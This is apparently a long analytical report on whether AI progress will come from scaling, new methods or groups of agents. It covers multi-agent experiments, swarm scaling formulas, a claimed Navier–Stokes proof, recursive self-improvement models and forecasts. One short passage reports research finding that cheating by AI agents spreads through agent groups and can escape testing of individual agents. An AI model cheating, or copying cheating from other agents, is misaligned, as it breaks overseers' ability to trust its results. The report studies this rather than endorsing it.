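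Agents can also fail to pass on what they know. Suppose four agents must choose between two suppliers. All four know that the first is cheaper, but only one knows that this supplier is about to go bankrupt. The group will choose well only if that agent speaks up and the others believe it despite an apparent consensus. Psychologists call this a hidden-profile problem, and human groups often get it wrong.

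*Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes a test of this kind that Anthropic ran on groups of four agents. After discussion, most model families chose correctly in only 17 to 36 percent of runs, while a single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time. The four agents had every fact they needed between them, so the entire loss came from how they communicated. One model, Mythos 5, was right about 85 percent of the time, and nobody knows why. The weakness therefore isn't inherent in groups of language models, and it could shrink in future models without anyone redesigning the group.

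### When sharing results helps

The best evidence for a benefit from communication comes from problems on which an agent can measure its own progress. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, gave copies of a model a shared directory where they could leave notes, failed experiments and working code. The agents had no assigned roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, a team of five agents succeeded about as often as 20 agents working separately, and the advantage grew with the size of the team.

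Teams of four also set records on two other problems.

| Problem | Best of four separate agents | Team of four | Previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing shapes made of squares (higher is better) | 0.893 | 0.922 | 0.894 |
| Shrinking a program that recognises handwritten digits (smaller is better) | 3,160 bytes | 1,957 bytes | 2,461 bytes |

Park and colleagues report that a team reliably solved a task that no single agent could solve. If that holds widely, groups can do more than finish the same work sooner. The ARC-AGI-3 result is less impressive in absolute terms, because even the best teams, made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved only about 8 percent of the tasks. The "four times as many" figure comes from comparing a team with separate agents, not with one agent given the whole team's compute, so it isolates the value of communication very well but doesn't measure the group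 gain.

These results are more consistent with those of Kim and colleagues than they first appear. Park and colleagues found that separate agents may do better when compute is scarce or progress is hard to measure, and 4,800 tokens is very little compute. What the agents share probably matters too. Earlier studies found that agents which exchange opinions often do no better than one agent reasoning alone. Agents can benefit from copying a working program that is 500 bytes shorter, whoever wrote it, but an opinion helps only as far as the group can judge it.

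A group can also improve by learning which members are useful. Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) did this in *Economy of Minds* with the agent market mentioned earlier, which auctions each step. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and whoever finishes the task collects the reward. Suppose agents A, B and C act in that order with bids of 2, 3 and 5, and the reward is 10. A pays 2 to the system and receives 3 from B, gaining 1. B pays 3 and receives 5, gaining 2. C pays 5 and collects 10, gaining 5. If the task fails, C loses the 5 it bid. An agent that sets up the next step well can therefore earn money even if it never finishes a task.

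Agents also pay rent. Those that go bankrupt leave the group, and rich ones produce slightly altered copies of themselves. All agents use the same underlying model, so only their instructions evolve.

Qi and colleagues limited each agent, for example to one tool or to very short answers, and compared the trained group with a single agent without those limits. On questions about company filings, the group rose from 45 to 60 percent, while the single agent scored 45. In designing how a chip should run a neural network, the group beat a single agent using the same model by about 9 percent. On a set of mathematics problems, the limited agents started at 15.9 percent and reached 43.9 in the average run and 57.0 in the best, compared with 51.9 for the single agent. The mathematics result is evidence that an economy can make weak agents much better, but it does not show that an economy reliably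 beats one good agent.

It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from the market. On the finance test, the group did no better than the single agent until it had trained on 30 tasks, during which its instructions kept improving. A single-agent baseline that also learned from experience reached 50 percent on the same test, so learning alone might account for about a third of the group's 15-point gain.

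Communication can also spread behaviour that nobody designed. Paglieri and colleagues reported in September 2026 that cheating and objections to cheating can both spread through a group of agents. Testing each agent alone could easily miss either one. For this reason, Bariach and Law (2026) argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that safety will depend on the environment the agents share as well as on building well-behaved individual models.

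### Ord's formula for speed and cost

Toby Ord's "Swarm Scaling" quantifies the trade-off between speed and total tokens, according to Clark's *Import AI 475* (2026). In Ord's main example, four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to perform equally well. Each of the four used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so in theory they could finish in about half the time.

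Ord describes the general pattern with a parameter, λ, that economists use for research teams. They call it the "stepping on toes" parameter, because people who work on the same problem get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work. If n agents use t tokens each, they do about as well as one agent that uses

n^λ × t

tokens. If λ were 1, ten agents would be worth one agent with ten times the tokens. Ord finds that they are worth one with three to five times the tokens, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. To match a single agent, a group therefore needs 1 / n^λ of the time and n^(1−λ) times the total tokens.

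Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours.

| Agents | Time if λ = 0.5 | Total cost if λ = 0.5 | Time if λ = 0.7 | Total cost if λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 hours | 2 times | 38 hours | 1.5 times |
| 100 | 10 hours | 10 times | 4 hours | 4 times |
| 10,000 | 1 hour | 100 times | 10 minutes | 16 times |

A company that has just discovered a security hole would probably pay ten times as much to close it by the evening, but would be much less willing to pay that premium for a routine report. The last row is only an illustration, because λ may not stay the same across such a wide range.

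At equal compute, the formula implies a negative group gain. If 100 agents share the tokens that one agent would have used, they do only as well as one agent with 10 to 25 percent of those tokens. But this assumes that the single agent can keep turning tokens into progress. Ord's earlier work on the cost of agents found that each model eventually stopped benefiting from extra compute. Past that point, more tokens no longer help a single agent, and the team's success on an otherwise unsolved task suggests that a group can sometimes get further.

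Ord had hoped that λ would turn out lower. With a lower λ, large numbers of AI researchers would speed up AI research less, and an intelligence explosion would be less likely.

### Naam's case that groups add speed more than intelligence

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he accepts that more agents help to solve many problems faster. But he argues that when the aim is to solve harder problems, the gains shrink very quickly as the group grows and may stop altogether, so even billions of copies of today's models might not make repeated breakthroughs.

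Ord and Naam agree more than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different things. Ord's formula converts agents into an equivalent number of tokens, but a model's score usually rises only with the logarithm of its tokens. Suppose a single agent gains 10 points from every tenfold increase in tokens. Ten times as many agents would add only 5 to 7 points, and 10,000 agents would add about 20 to 28. The same 10,000 agents could do the original work roughly 100 to 630 times faster, so a group can be much faster than a single agent without scoring much higher on a test.

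Naam mainly criticizes forecasts in which huge numbers of AI researchers set off an intelligence explosion. He compares the growth curves these forecasts assume with curves from experiments. On one chart, he scales each curve so that the gain from one to ten agents equals one unit, then extends the curves to a billion agents. At that point, the gains the forecasts assume are orders of magnitude larger than those extrapolated from the experiments.

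Small differences between curves become very large when the curves are extended this far. If every tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount of ability, a billion agents reach 9 units on such a chart. If ability grows with the square root of the number of agents, they reach about 14,600. At 100 agents, the two curves are at 2 and about 4 units. Experiments with small groups might distinguish these curves, but they can't show that either one continues to a billion. Naam's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume large gains, but much weaker evidence that the gains will stay small.

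Naam says the data are thinner than he would like and that the returns may change. He lists measures to track and makes predictions about newly released data from Anthropic, which he treats as a natural experiment. He also leaves open whether groups can produce new concepts, which he considers the harder question. The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, finds the argument interesting but isn't sure how much it matters while the underlying models keep improving steadily. Clark expects returns to rise as developers learn to get agents to coordinate, and points to an attack on the AI company Hugging Face as a case where agents achieved more together than they would have separately.

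Speed and intelligence are also harder to tell apart on very long problems. If one agent would need 50 years to find a proof and a group finds it in a week, the group has only added speed by Naam's definition. But for anyone waiting for the proof, the group has solved a problem that a single agent could not solve in practice.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The most famous result credited to a large group of agents is OpenAI's solution of a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that a flow can break down when a fluid starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force, because it can form a shrinking vortex whose speed grows without limit in a finite time.

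OpenAI started agents on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others on September 1, in groups whose members could message each other. The group that found the Navier–Stokes proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and took 88 hours. Work on this problem used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages, or roughly one message for every 48,000 tokens. The agents in this group spent most of their effort on their own work, unlike those in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

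It is hard to tell how much the group added, because several other things changed at the same time. The agents ran on a new internal model that OpenAI describes as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", and OpenAI replaced it with a further-trained version during the run. The run also used an enormous amount of compute. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, called it a "very expensive process" in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, though he expects such costs to fall.

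OpenAI's mathematicians also directed the agents, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Staff told some groups to look for a proof that flows always stay smooth and others to look for a counterexample. When a smaller group solved a related problem, staff moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them that solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Similar sharing helped in Park and colleagues' experiments, but here people decided when to do it, and OpenAI chose which problem to concentrate on.

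Outsiders may even have influenced the choice of problem. OpenAI began work after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. The rumours concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that word of their method reached OpenAI, which then used its model to complete the work. OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and that the proofs differ significantly. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. Whoever is right, a rumour that a famous problem has been solved is useful information, because it makes a huge search look worthwhile.

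OpenAI's account doesn't compare the result with what one agent, or 10,000 agents that never communicated, would have achieved with the same model and number of tokens. Ord's formula gives a very rough estimate for one agent. If the formula held for a group this large, one agent would have needed one to six years to do what the group did in 88 hours, but only 1 to 8 billion tokens. On this estimate, the group finished sooner but used 16 to 100 times as many tokens. The estimate also assumes that one agent could have stayed productive for years, which nobody has shown.

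The related problem asks the same question about the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity. OpenAI's agents solved a version of it with no outside force. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours, or at most 5,000 agent-hours. If all 10,000 agents in the larger group ran for the full 88 hours, they used 880,000 agent-hours. A group less than a hundredth of the size therefore produced a major result, which then guided the larger effort, so the new model's abilities clearly mattered a lot, not just the number of agents.

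AI has also found important results on a much smaller budget. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers can't forge. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, and finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000. That budget could have paid for many copies of the model running in parallel, so the work may have involved more than one agent. The problems are too different for the costs to show which approach is more efficient. But experts had missed the attack in two years of reviewing HAWK, and finding it didn't require anything like 10,000 agents.

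These cases suggest that the Navier–Stokes proof required a strong model and a lot of compute, and that the group made it possible to use that compute within a few days. It is still unclear whether the agents, by communicating, also found ideas that separate searches would have missed. The 2.7 million messages may help answer this, but someone would first have to trace which ideas in the final proof came from which agents.

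### Small groups, short tasks and similar agents

A company run by AI might need thousands of agents, but most of the controlled studies use far fewer. Anthropic's hidden-profile test used four, Kim and colleagues used up to nine, and Park and colleagues used up to a few dozen. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that large groups might start to specialise or form hierarchies without instructions, or might be overwhelmed by messages, and that their experiments can't show which would happen.

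The tasks are short as well. The Navier–Stokes effort used about 27 million times as many tokens as an average attempt in Kim and colleagues' study. Some benefits of working together, such as building tools for other agents or learning whom to trust, take time to develop and would hardly appear in an attempt of 4,800 tokens. Over several months, agents could also lose track of who had agreed to do what, or keep building on a mistake made in the first week. Short tests may therefore underestimate both the benefits and the problems. Kim and colleagues also used only 20 tasks for each combination on the two software tests, which leaves a typical margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

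Nearly all the groups consist of copies of one model or of closely related models. Copies share blind spots, so a more varied group might do better. In a small test with 13 mixed groups on BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues found little sign of this. Centralised groups that mixed models scored 12.6 points lower on average than groups of only the stronger model, and decentralised ones scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their strongest member. But the mixtures often combined a strong model with a weaker one, so a fairer test of diversity would combine equally strong models that fail on different problems.

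The designs in these studies may also soon be outdated. Kim and colleagues used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and fixed in advance which agents could communicate with each other. Ethan Mollick, who teaches and studies management, had expected that people would need to design groups of agents as carefully as companies, but in *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026) he writes that he was wrong, because newer models can organise the work themselves. A model that works alone when a group would do worse would avoid the losses on PlanCraft. Agents might also come to exchange their internal activity directly instead of writing messages, which Kim and colleagues think could greatly reduce the overhead of coordination.

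A decisive experiment would give one agent, 10,000 separate agents and 10,000 communicating agents the same model, the same hard problems and the same total number of tokens. Each attempt would cost millions of dollars, which few organisations can afford now, but the price should drop. Genewein and colleagues use a fourfold yearly fall in costs as a conservative estimate. At that rate, a run that costs $3 million today would cost less than $200,000 in two years and about $3 in ten.

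## How AI research done by AI links the three paths

As agents get cheaper, AI companies can use more of them for AI research. If the agents find a better training method or write faster software, the same chips can run more agents, which then look for further improvements. This loop, called recursive improvement, connects the three paths because the agents need compute to run, their organisation affects how much they get done, and their research produces new methods. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned in September that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion.

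### From steady inputs to a sudden speed-up

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe a company's research labour L with a short formula:

L = H + A × K / c

H is the number of human researchers, A is the quality of the company's algorithms, K is the compute it uses to run AI, and c is the compute that one AI researcher needs. Better algorithms therefore add researchers just as more chips do.

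Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and enough AI to do the work of ten more. If A × K grows tenfold a year, the usual estimate for effective compute, total research labour rises from the equivalent of 1,010 researchers to 1,100 after one year, 2,000 after two and 11,000 after three. It grows by 9 percent in the first year and more than fivefold in the third, although the AI part grows at the same rate throughout. By the end of the third year AI does most of the research, so A should start to grow faster.

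Recursive improvement can take many forms, as Genewein and colleagues point out, and each path has at least one. On the path of new methods, AI can find better designs. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, found algorithms that cut the training time of a language model by 1 percent. That equals about three days of progress if algorithmic efficiency triples each year. AI can also create or select better training data for its successors, which helps scaling continue when human text runs short. Genewein and colleagues think reasoning models are plausibly doing this already. In groups of AI systems, AI can find a better division of labour among agents, so a group of the same size gets more research done.

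### How quickly each doubling follows the last

Researchers who study this loop, including Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, often describe its strength with a number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI work a fixed set of chips can do.

In the simplest model, hardware stays fixed and AI does all the research, so doubling efficiency also doubles the speed of research. If r is 2, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of only 2^(1/2), or 1.41, for efficiency to double. Each doubling then takes 1.41 times as much effort as the last, but the researchers work twice as fast, so it takes 1.41 / 2 = 0.71 times as long. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much effort as the last and therefore twice as long. In general, the time for each doubling is the time for the last one multiplied by

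2^(1/r − 1)

The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 times | 341 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 8.2 years |
| 1 | the same | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 2.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 1.1 years |

When r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, meaning the growth rate keeps rising. If r is 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 14 months. Genewein and colleagues note that in real, finite systems, frictions usually slow growth long before that point and produce an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows when those frictions would start in automated AI research.

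The pace of progress over ten doublings does not change abruptly at r = 1, which people often treat as the line between explosive progress and progress that fizzles out. An r of 0.8 still gives a thousandfold gain in about eight years.

The model leaves out a lot. It keeps r constant, although software can't become more efficient forever. Its researchers never wait for a training run or for chips to test an idea on, and they never need a person's help. It also measures only efficiency. A thousandfold gain lets a company run a thousand times as many copies of an AI system, but making the system smarter is a separate step.

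### Estimating r from past research

People have done most AI research so far, so any estimate of r comes from their record. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, efficiency doubles about 1.6 times a year. That makes r about 1.6 if cumulative research effort doubles each year, but only about 0.8 if it grows fourfold. The estimate therefore depends on what counts as effort. Research compute per employee has grown a lot, so counting only people gives a higher r than counting compute as well.

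An r above 1 is compatible with ideas becoming much harder to find, although people often argue for a low r on the grounds that research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues reported that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The number of researchers doubled about four times while chip density doubled about twenty times, which gives an r of roughly 5. The true figure is probably lower because chip companies also spent far more on equipment.

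Whitfill and Wu's model splits r into two parts:

r = λ / (1 − φ)

φ describes how past progress affects the difficulty of further progress, and values below 1 mean that each proportional improvement is harder than the last. λ is the penalty for working in parallel, the same "stepping on toes" parameter that Toby Ord estimated for groups of agents at about 0.5 to 0.7. If φ were 0.4, those two values of λ would give an r of about 0.8 and 1.2. Better coordination among agents might therefore be enough to turn a slowing loop into an accelerating one. Ord's estimate doesn't come from AI research, however, so λ could be quite different there.

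Published estimates of r vary widely. According to Whitfill and Wu, a 2024 review by Ege Erdil and two colleagues found it possible that r exceeds 1, but the evidence was imperfect and differed between fields. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If the strength of the loop is proportional to r, this puts r between about 0.1 and 0.2. Naam calls the calibration tentative and says the field needs better data.

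### Waiting for experiments

Even with a high r, AI researchers could run out of chips to test their ideas on. Whether this would stop the loop depends on how easily careful thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, a company can make up for scarce compute with more labour, but if it is below 1, the company needs both.

The table shows how total research effort changes in Whitfill and Wu's formula when labour grows but research compute doesn't, assuming the two start out equally important.

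| Research labour multiplied by | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 1,000 | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |

With σ at 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers can at most double the effort. An explosion on fixed hardware would then require φ above 1, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

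The estimate of σ is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute between 2014 and 2024 as prices changed. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which means labour can easily replace compute.

But the largest models also grew during those years, so testing at close to full size became more expensive even as each calculation got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

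The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. The optimistic result also depends on how they calculated compute prices. With a different calculation, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold.

How much compute limits AI research depends largely on what researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test with a thousandth of the compute reliably predicts the full-scale result, a laboratory can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-scale experiment. AI systems that were better than people at making such predictions would ease this limit as they improved. But some methods show their full benefit only at large scale, so small tests would miss them.

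The shortage could also ease without better predictions. If a company's total supply of chips grows faster than its largest training runs, the company can run more full-sized experiments each year.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists three possible bottlenecks besides experiments: human labour for tasks that agents can't do, compute for running the agents, and compute for training new models. Removing one may simply leave another to limit progress.

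### Measurements inside OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that before June 2026, agents in the company's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

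Research has grown much less than AI activity. Naam reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. That is about 7 percent more experiments for each doubling of token use. Some of the growth in experiments may be due to OpenAI's larger supply of chips rather than its agents.

Counting experiments could also underestimate what the agents contribute. One well-designed experiment can be worth several poor ones, and OpenAI's agents do a lot of troubleshooting that may save researchers time without adding to the count. Attendance fell at several teams' help sessions for researchers, and one team has stopped holding them so it can work on other improvements.

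People are still a bottleneck. OpenAI's agents needed at least one human intervention in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. The agents used very few of their tokens for high-level planning, and people still decide which ideas to pursue.

The best evidence that AI is speeding up research comes from Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study there, between August and October, in which a small METR team examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

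The twofold estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. But METR could see the material and drew its own conclusions, so its estimate is more credible than a company's survey of how productive its staff feel.

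Both sets of findings could be right, since they cover different companies and use different measures. Agents might add few experiments at OpenAI while helping Anthropic choose better ones. The findings also differ in date, since Naam wrote in September and METR published its assessment in November.

We can't infer r from a faster pace, however, because handing work to agents raises research effort, which speeds up progress whether r is high or low. With fixed hardware and an r of 0.5, progress would later slow again as ideas got harder to find, whereas with an r of 2 it would keep accelerating. One measurement of the pace can't distinguish these cases, but several over the next year might.

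### Superhuman researchers in 2027 or full automation in 2040

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, treats METR's assessment as a sign that the loop has started. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. This is close to the result of crediting AI with 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74).

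They stress that a 1.7-fold speed-up in progress is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. For example, if progress rises only with the square root of research labour because compute is limited, AI would have to multiply labour by about 2.9 to produce that speed-up.

All of the update's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

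The forecast draws on several methods. One extends the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose promising ideas, and gives a superhuman researcher by July or September 2027. Another extrapolates from staff reports of how much AI helps them and gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to scenarios that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives a median of February 2027. The date moves later if the speed-up is also assumed to have been only 1.2-fold in May, because the speed-up usually grows faster than that in the full model.

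Several of these methods depend on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at under 4 percent. Lifland and colleagues see this as a reason to shorten their timelines. It could equally mean that METR's estimate is too high or that the model is wrong, and they haven't worked out why the model's forecast was off.

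Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that it will compound. In his November 27 debate with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, Erdil put the chance of a software-only explosion in the next three years at 10 to 20 percent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Patel, who hosted the debate, gives Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

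In the event Erdil has in mind, AI would have to keep improving its own efficiency over many orders of magnitude, with a fixed pool of compute and little new data from outside. It would also have to produce roughly ten years of progress in six months, which is 20 times the normal pace.

The r model shows why so much improvement might be necessary. If full automation makes progress five times as fast as before, and the loop then has to raise this to 20 times, efficiency must first grow 16-fold with r at 2, or about 4,100-fold with r at 1.2. Both values of r are above the threshold, but the lower one leaves much more room for a shortage of chips or ideas to slow progress first. Someone could therefore accept METR's estimate, believe that r is a little above 1, and still agree with Erdil.

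Kokotajlo replies that faster research would remove many of the obstacles. He expects current models' need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once AI does all the research. This is plausible, but there is little sign so far that AI researchers can solve that problem. Erdil's 10 to 20 percent is also a high probability for such an extreme event, so the two forecasts are closer than the dates 2027 and 2040 suggest.

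### If single models stall near human level

The loop could matter even if individual models stopped getting smarter. If models stalled at the level of a good human researcher while companies kept buying chips and finding cheaper ways to run each copy, the number of copies would still grow tenfold a year under the usual estimate. Genewein and colleagues calculate that for each copy companies can run today, companies could run more copies in ten years than there are people on Earth.

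Suppose a company starts with 10,000 AI researchers and has 10 million three years later. With no penalty for working in parallel, research would go 1,000 times as fast. If Ord's formula still holds for groups of this size, it would go 32 to 126 times as fast. At 3.75-fold a year, the company's physical compute would grow about 53-fold over the same period. If every advance needs a fixed amount of experimental compute, the main limit would be poor coordination at the lower end of Ord's range and a shortage of chips at the upper end.

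Growing hardware also changes the effect of a low r. With fixed hardware, an r of 0.5 makes each doubling take twice as long as the last. When hardware keeps growing, it adds researchers even if software doesn't improve. Efficiency then settles into doubling r / (1 − r) times as often as hardware does. At an r of 0.5, efficiency grows as fast as hardware, or 3.75-fold a year. At an r of 0.2, near the top of the range implied by Naam's estimate, it grows about 1.4-fold a year. The loop doesn't explode in either case, but it continues as long as companies can keep adding chips.

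The effects of a stall depend heavily on which abilities the models lack. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates improvements that get more AI research out of each unit of compute from those that reduce the share of tasks only people can do. In a stall, only the first kind continues. Suppose the models can't choose research projects, so 500 people have to, and each can choose 200 a year. The company can then start at most 100,000 projects a year, whether it has one million agents or 10 million. The extra agents can only make each project more thorough or finish it sooner.

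AI could still transform the economy without getting past this point. Genewein and colleagues use the term "Cognitive Industrialization" for a future in which the mental work today's AI can do becomes a cheap commodity, as manufactured goods did with factories. They expect this to happen to a fair degree even if the best models hardly improve. They also warn that prices may fall more slowly than the trends suggest, because AI research could absorb much of the new compute and companies defending against cyberattacks may always need the largest models.

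A stall might not last, because many of the agents would be looking for a way to end it. Ten million researchers could test far more combinations of existing ideas than today's laboratories can, and one of these might be the next major method. But copies of one model share its blind spots, so adding more copies won't produce an idea that the model can't generate.

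## Which observations would tell the paths apart

When AI progress speeds up, the cause could be larger training runs, a better method, better-organised agents, or AI researchers working on all three. A signpost is an observation that is much more likely if one path is driving progress than if another is. A path "drives" progress if it contributes more of the recent gains than either of the other two.

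### What makes a good signpost

A record benchmark score does little to tell the paths apart, because all three would produce record scores. It is much more informative if the model used no more compute than its predecessor, since scaling alone can't explain the improvement.

Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should change someone's mind. Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that an observer gives scaling a 60 percent chance of being the main driver, and a new method and groups of agents 20 percent each. The observer also thinks the chance that a single model will jump two years ahead of the trend within three years, at unchanged compute, is 5 percent if scaling is the main driver, 50 percent if a new method is, and 10 percent if groups are. If the jump happens, the observer should lower the probability for scaling to 20 percent, raise the one for a new method to about 67 percent,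 and lower the one for groups to about 13 percent.

| Main driver | Before | Chance of the jump | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 60% | 5% | 3% | 20% |
| New method | 20% | 50% | 10% | 67% |
| Groups | 20% | 10% | 2% | 13% |

Dividing each product by their total, 15 percent, gives the last column. Only the ratios between the three estimates matter, so 1, 10 and 2 percent would give the same result.

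Three years without such a jump would also be evidence, though weaker. It would raise the probability of steady scaling to 67 percent and lower that of a new method to 12 percent.

The result depends heavily on whether the observer knows how much compute was used. Suppose the company keeps this secret, and a two-year jump with any amount of compute has a 30 percent chance under scaling. If the other two estimates stay the same, the observer ends up at 60, 33 and 7 percent, as confident in scaling as before.

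An observer could also count the same evidence twice. If two indices showed the jump and the observer treated them as independent, the probability of the new-methods path would rise to 93 percent. Epoch AI found that its capability index and METR's time horizons both began rising faster in 2024, but *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the EA Forum, suggests that both changes may reflect the same measurement artefact, since the benchmarks depend on what current models can do.

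### Five signposts and where they stand

| Signpost | If scaling leads | If a new method leads | If groups lead | How to measure it | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departure from the trend on a combined index | Rare unless compute also jumps | A jump or lasting speed-up at similar compute | Appears mainly when agents may work together | Fix the trend line in advance and express the gap in years | Pace at Anthropic roughly doubled, but no two-year jump in one model |
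| Share of gains explained by compute | Most | Little | Little, once the test counts all the agents' compute | Compare growth in training compute with growth in effective compute | About half in earlier estimates, probably less at Anthropic recently |
| Group against one model at equal total compute | No gain | No gain | A clear gain that grows with better models | Same model, tasks and total tokens | Near zero on average, large on some tasks that split |
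| How quickly rivals match a breakthrough | When they have enough chips | When they learn or rediscover the method | When they copy the organisation or train models to cooperate | Months until a rival reaches the same score | OpenAI's releases two to three months behind Anthropic's |
| Whether top results need many agents | No, if one agent has enough compute | No | Yes | Repeat the work with one agent and with separate agents | Unclear, because nobody has published such a comparison |

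A two-year jump is a high threshold. Anthropic fitted a straight line to its models' scores on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, up to Claude Opus 4.6. The slope was about 13.6 points a year, so a two-year jump would be about 27 points. Even with reasoning training, OpenAI's o1 scored only 15.5 points more than GPT-4o. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above Anthropic's line, or about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above it.

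Smaller jumps are harder to judge because the verdict depends on the baseline. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3, while its best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, compares this gap to the step from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, and a commenter replies that the new score is on trend at that pace. But at 13.6 points a year, the 6.9-point gap equals about six months of progress. Someone who picks the baseline after seeing the score could therefore call it either a jump or normal progress.

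The share of gains that compute explains is easiest to calculate on a logarithmic scale:

share = log(growth in training compute) ÷ log(growth in effective compute)

If training compute grows fourfold in a year and effective compute grows fortyfold, compute explains about 38 percent of the gain on a log scale. This share counts only the compute used in the training run. A fair estimate would also include the contribution of compute used in the experiments that led to better methods.

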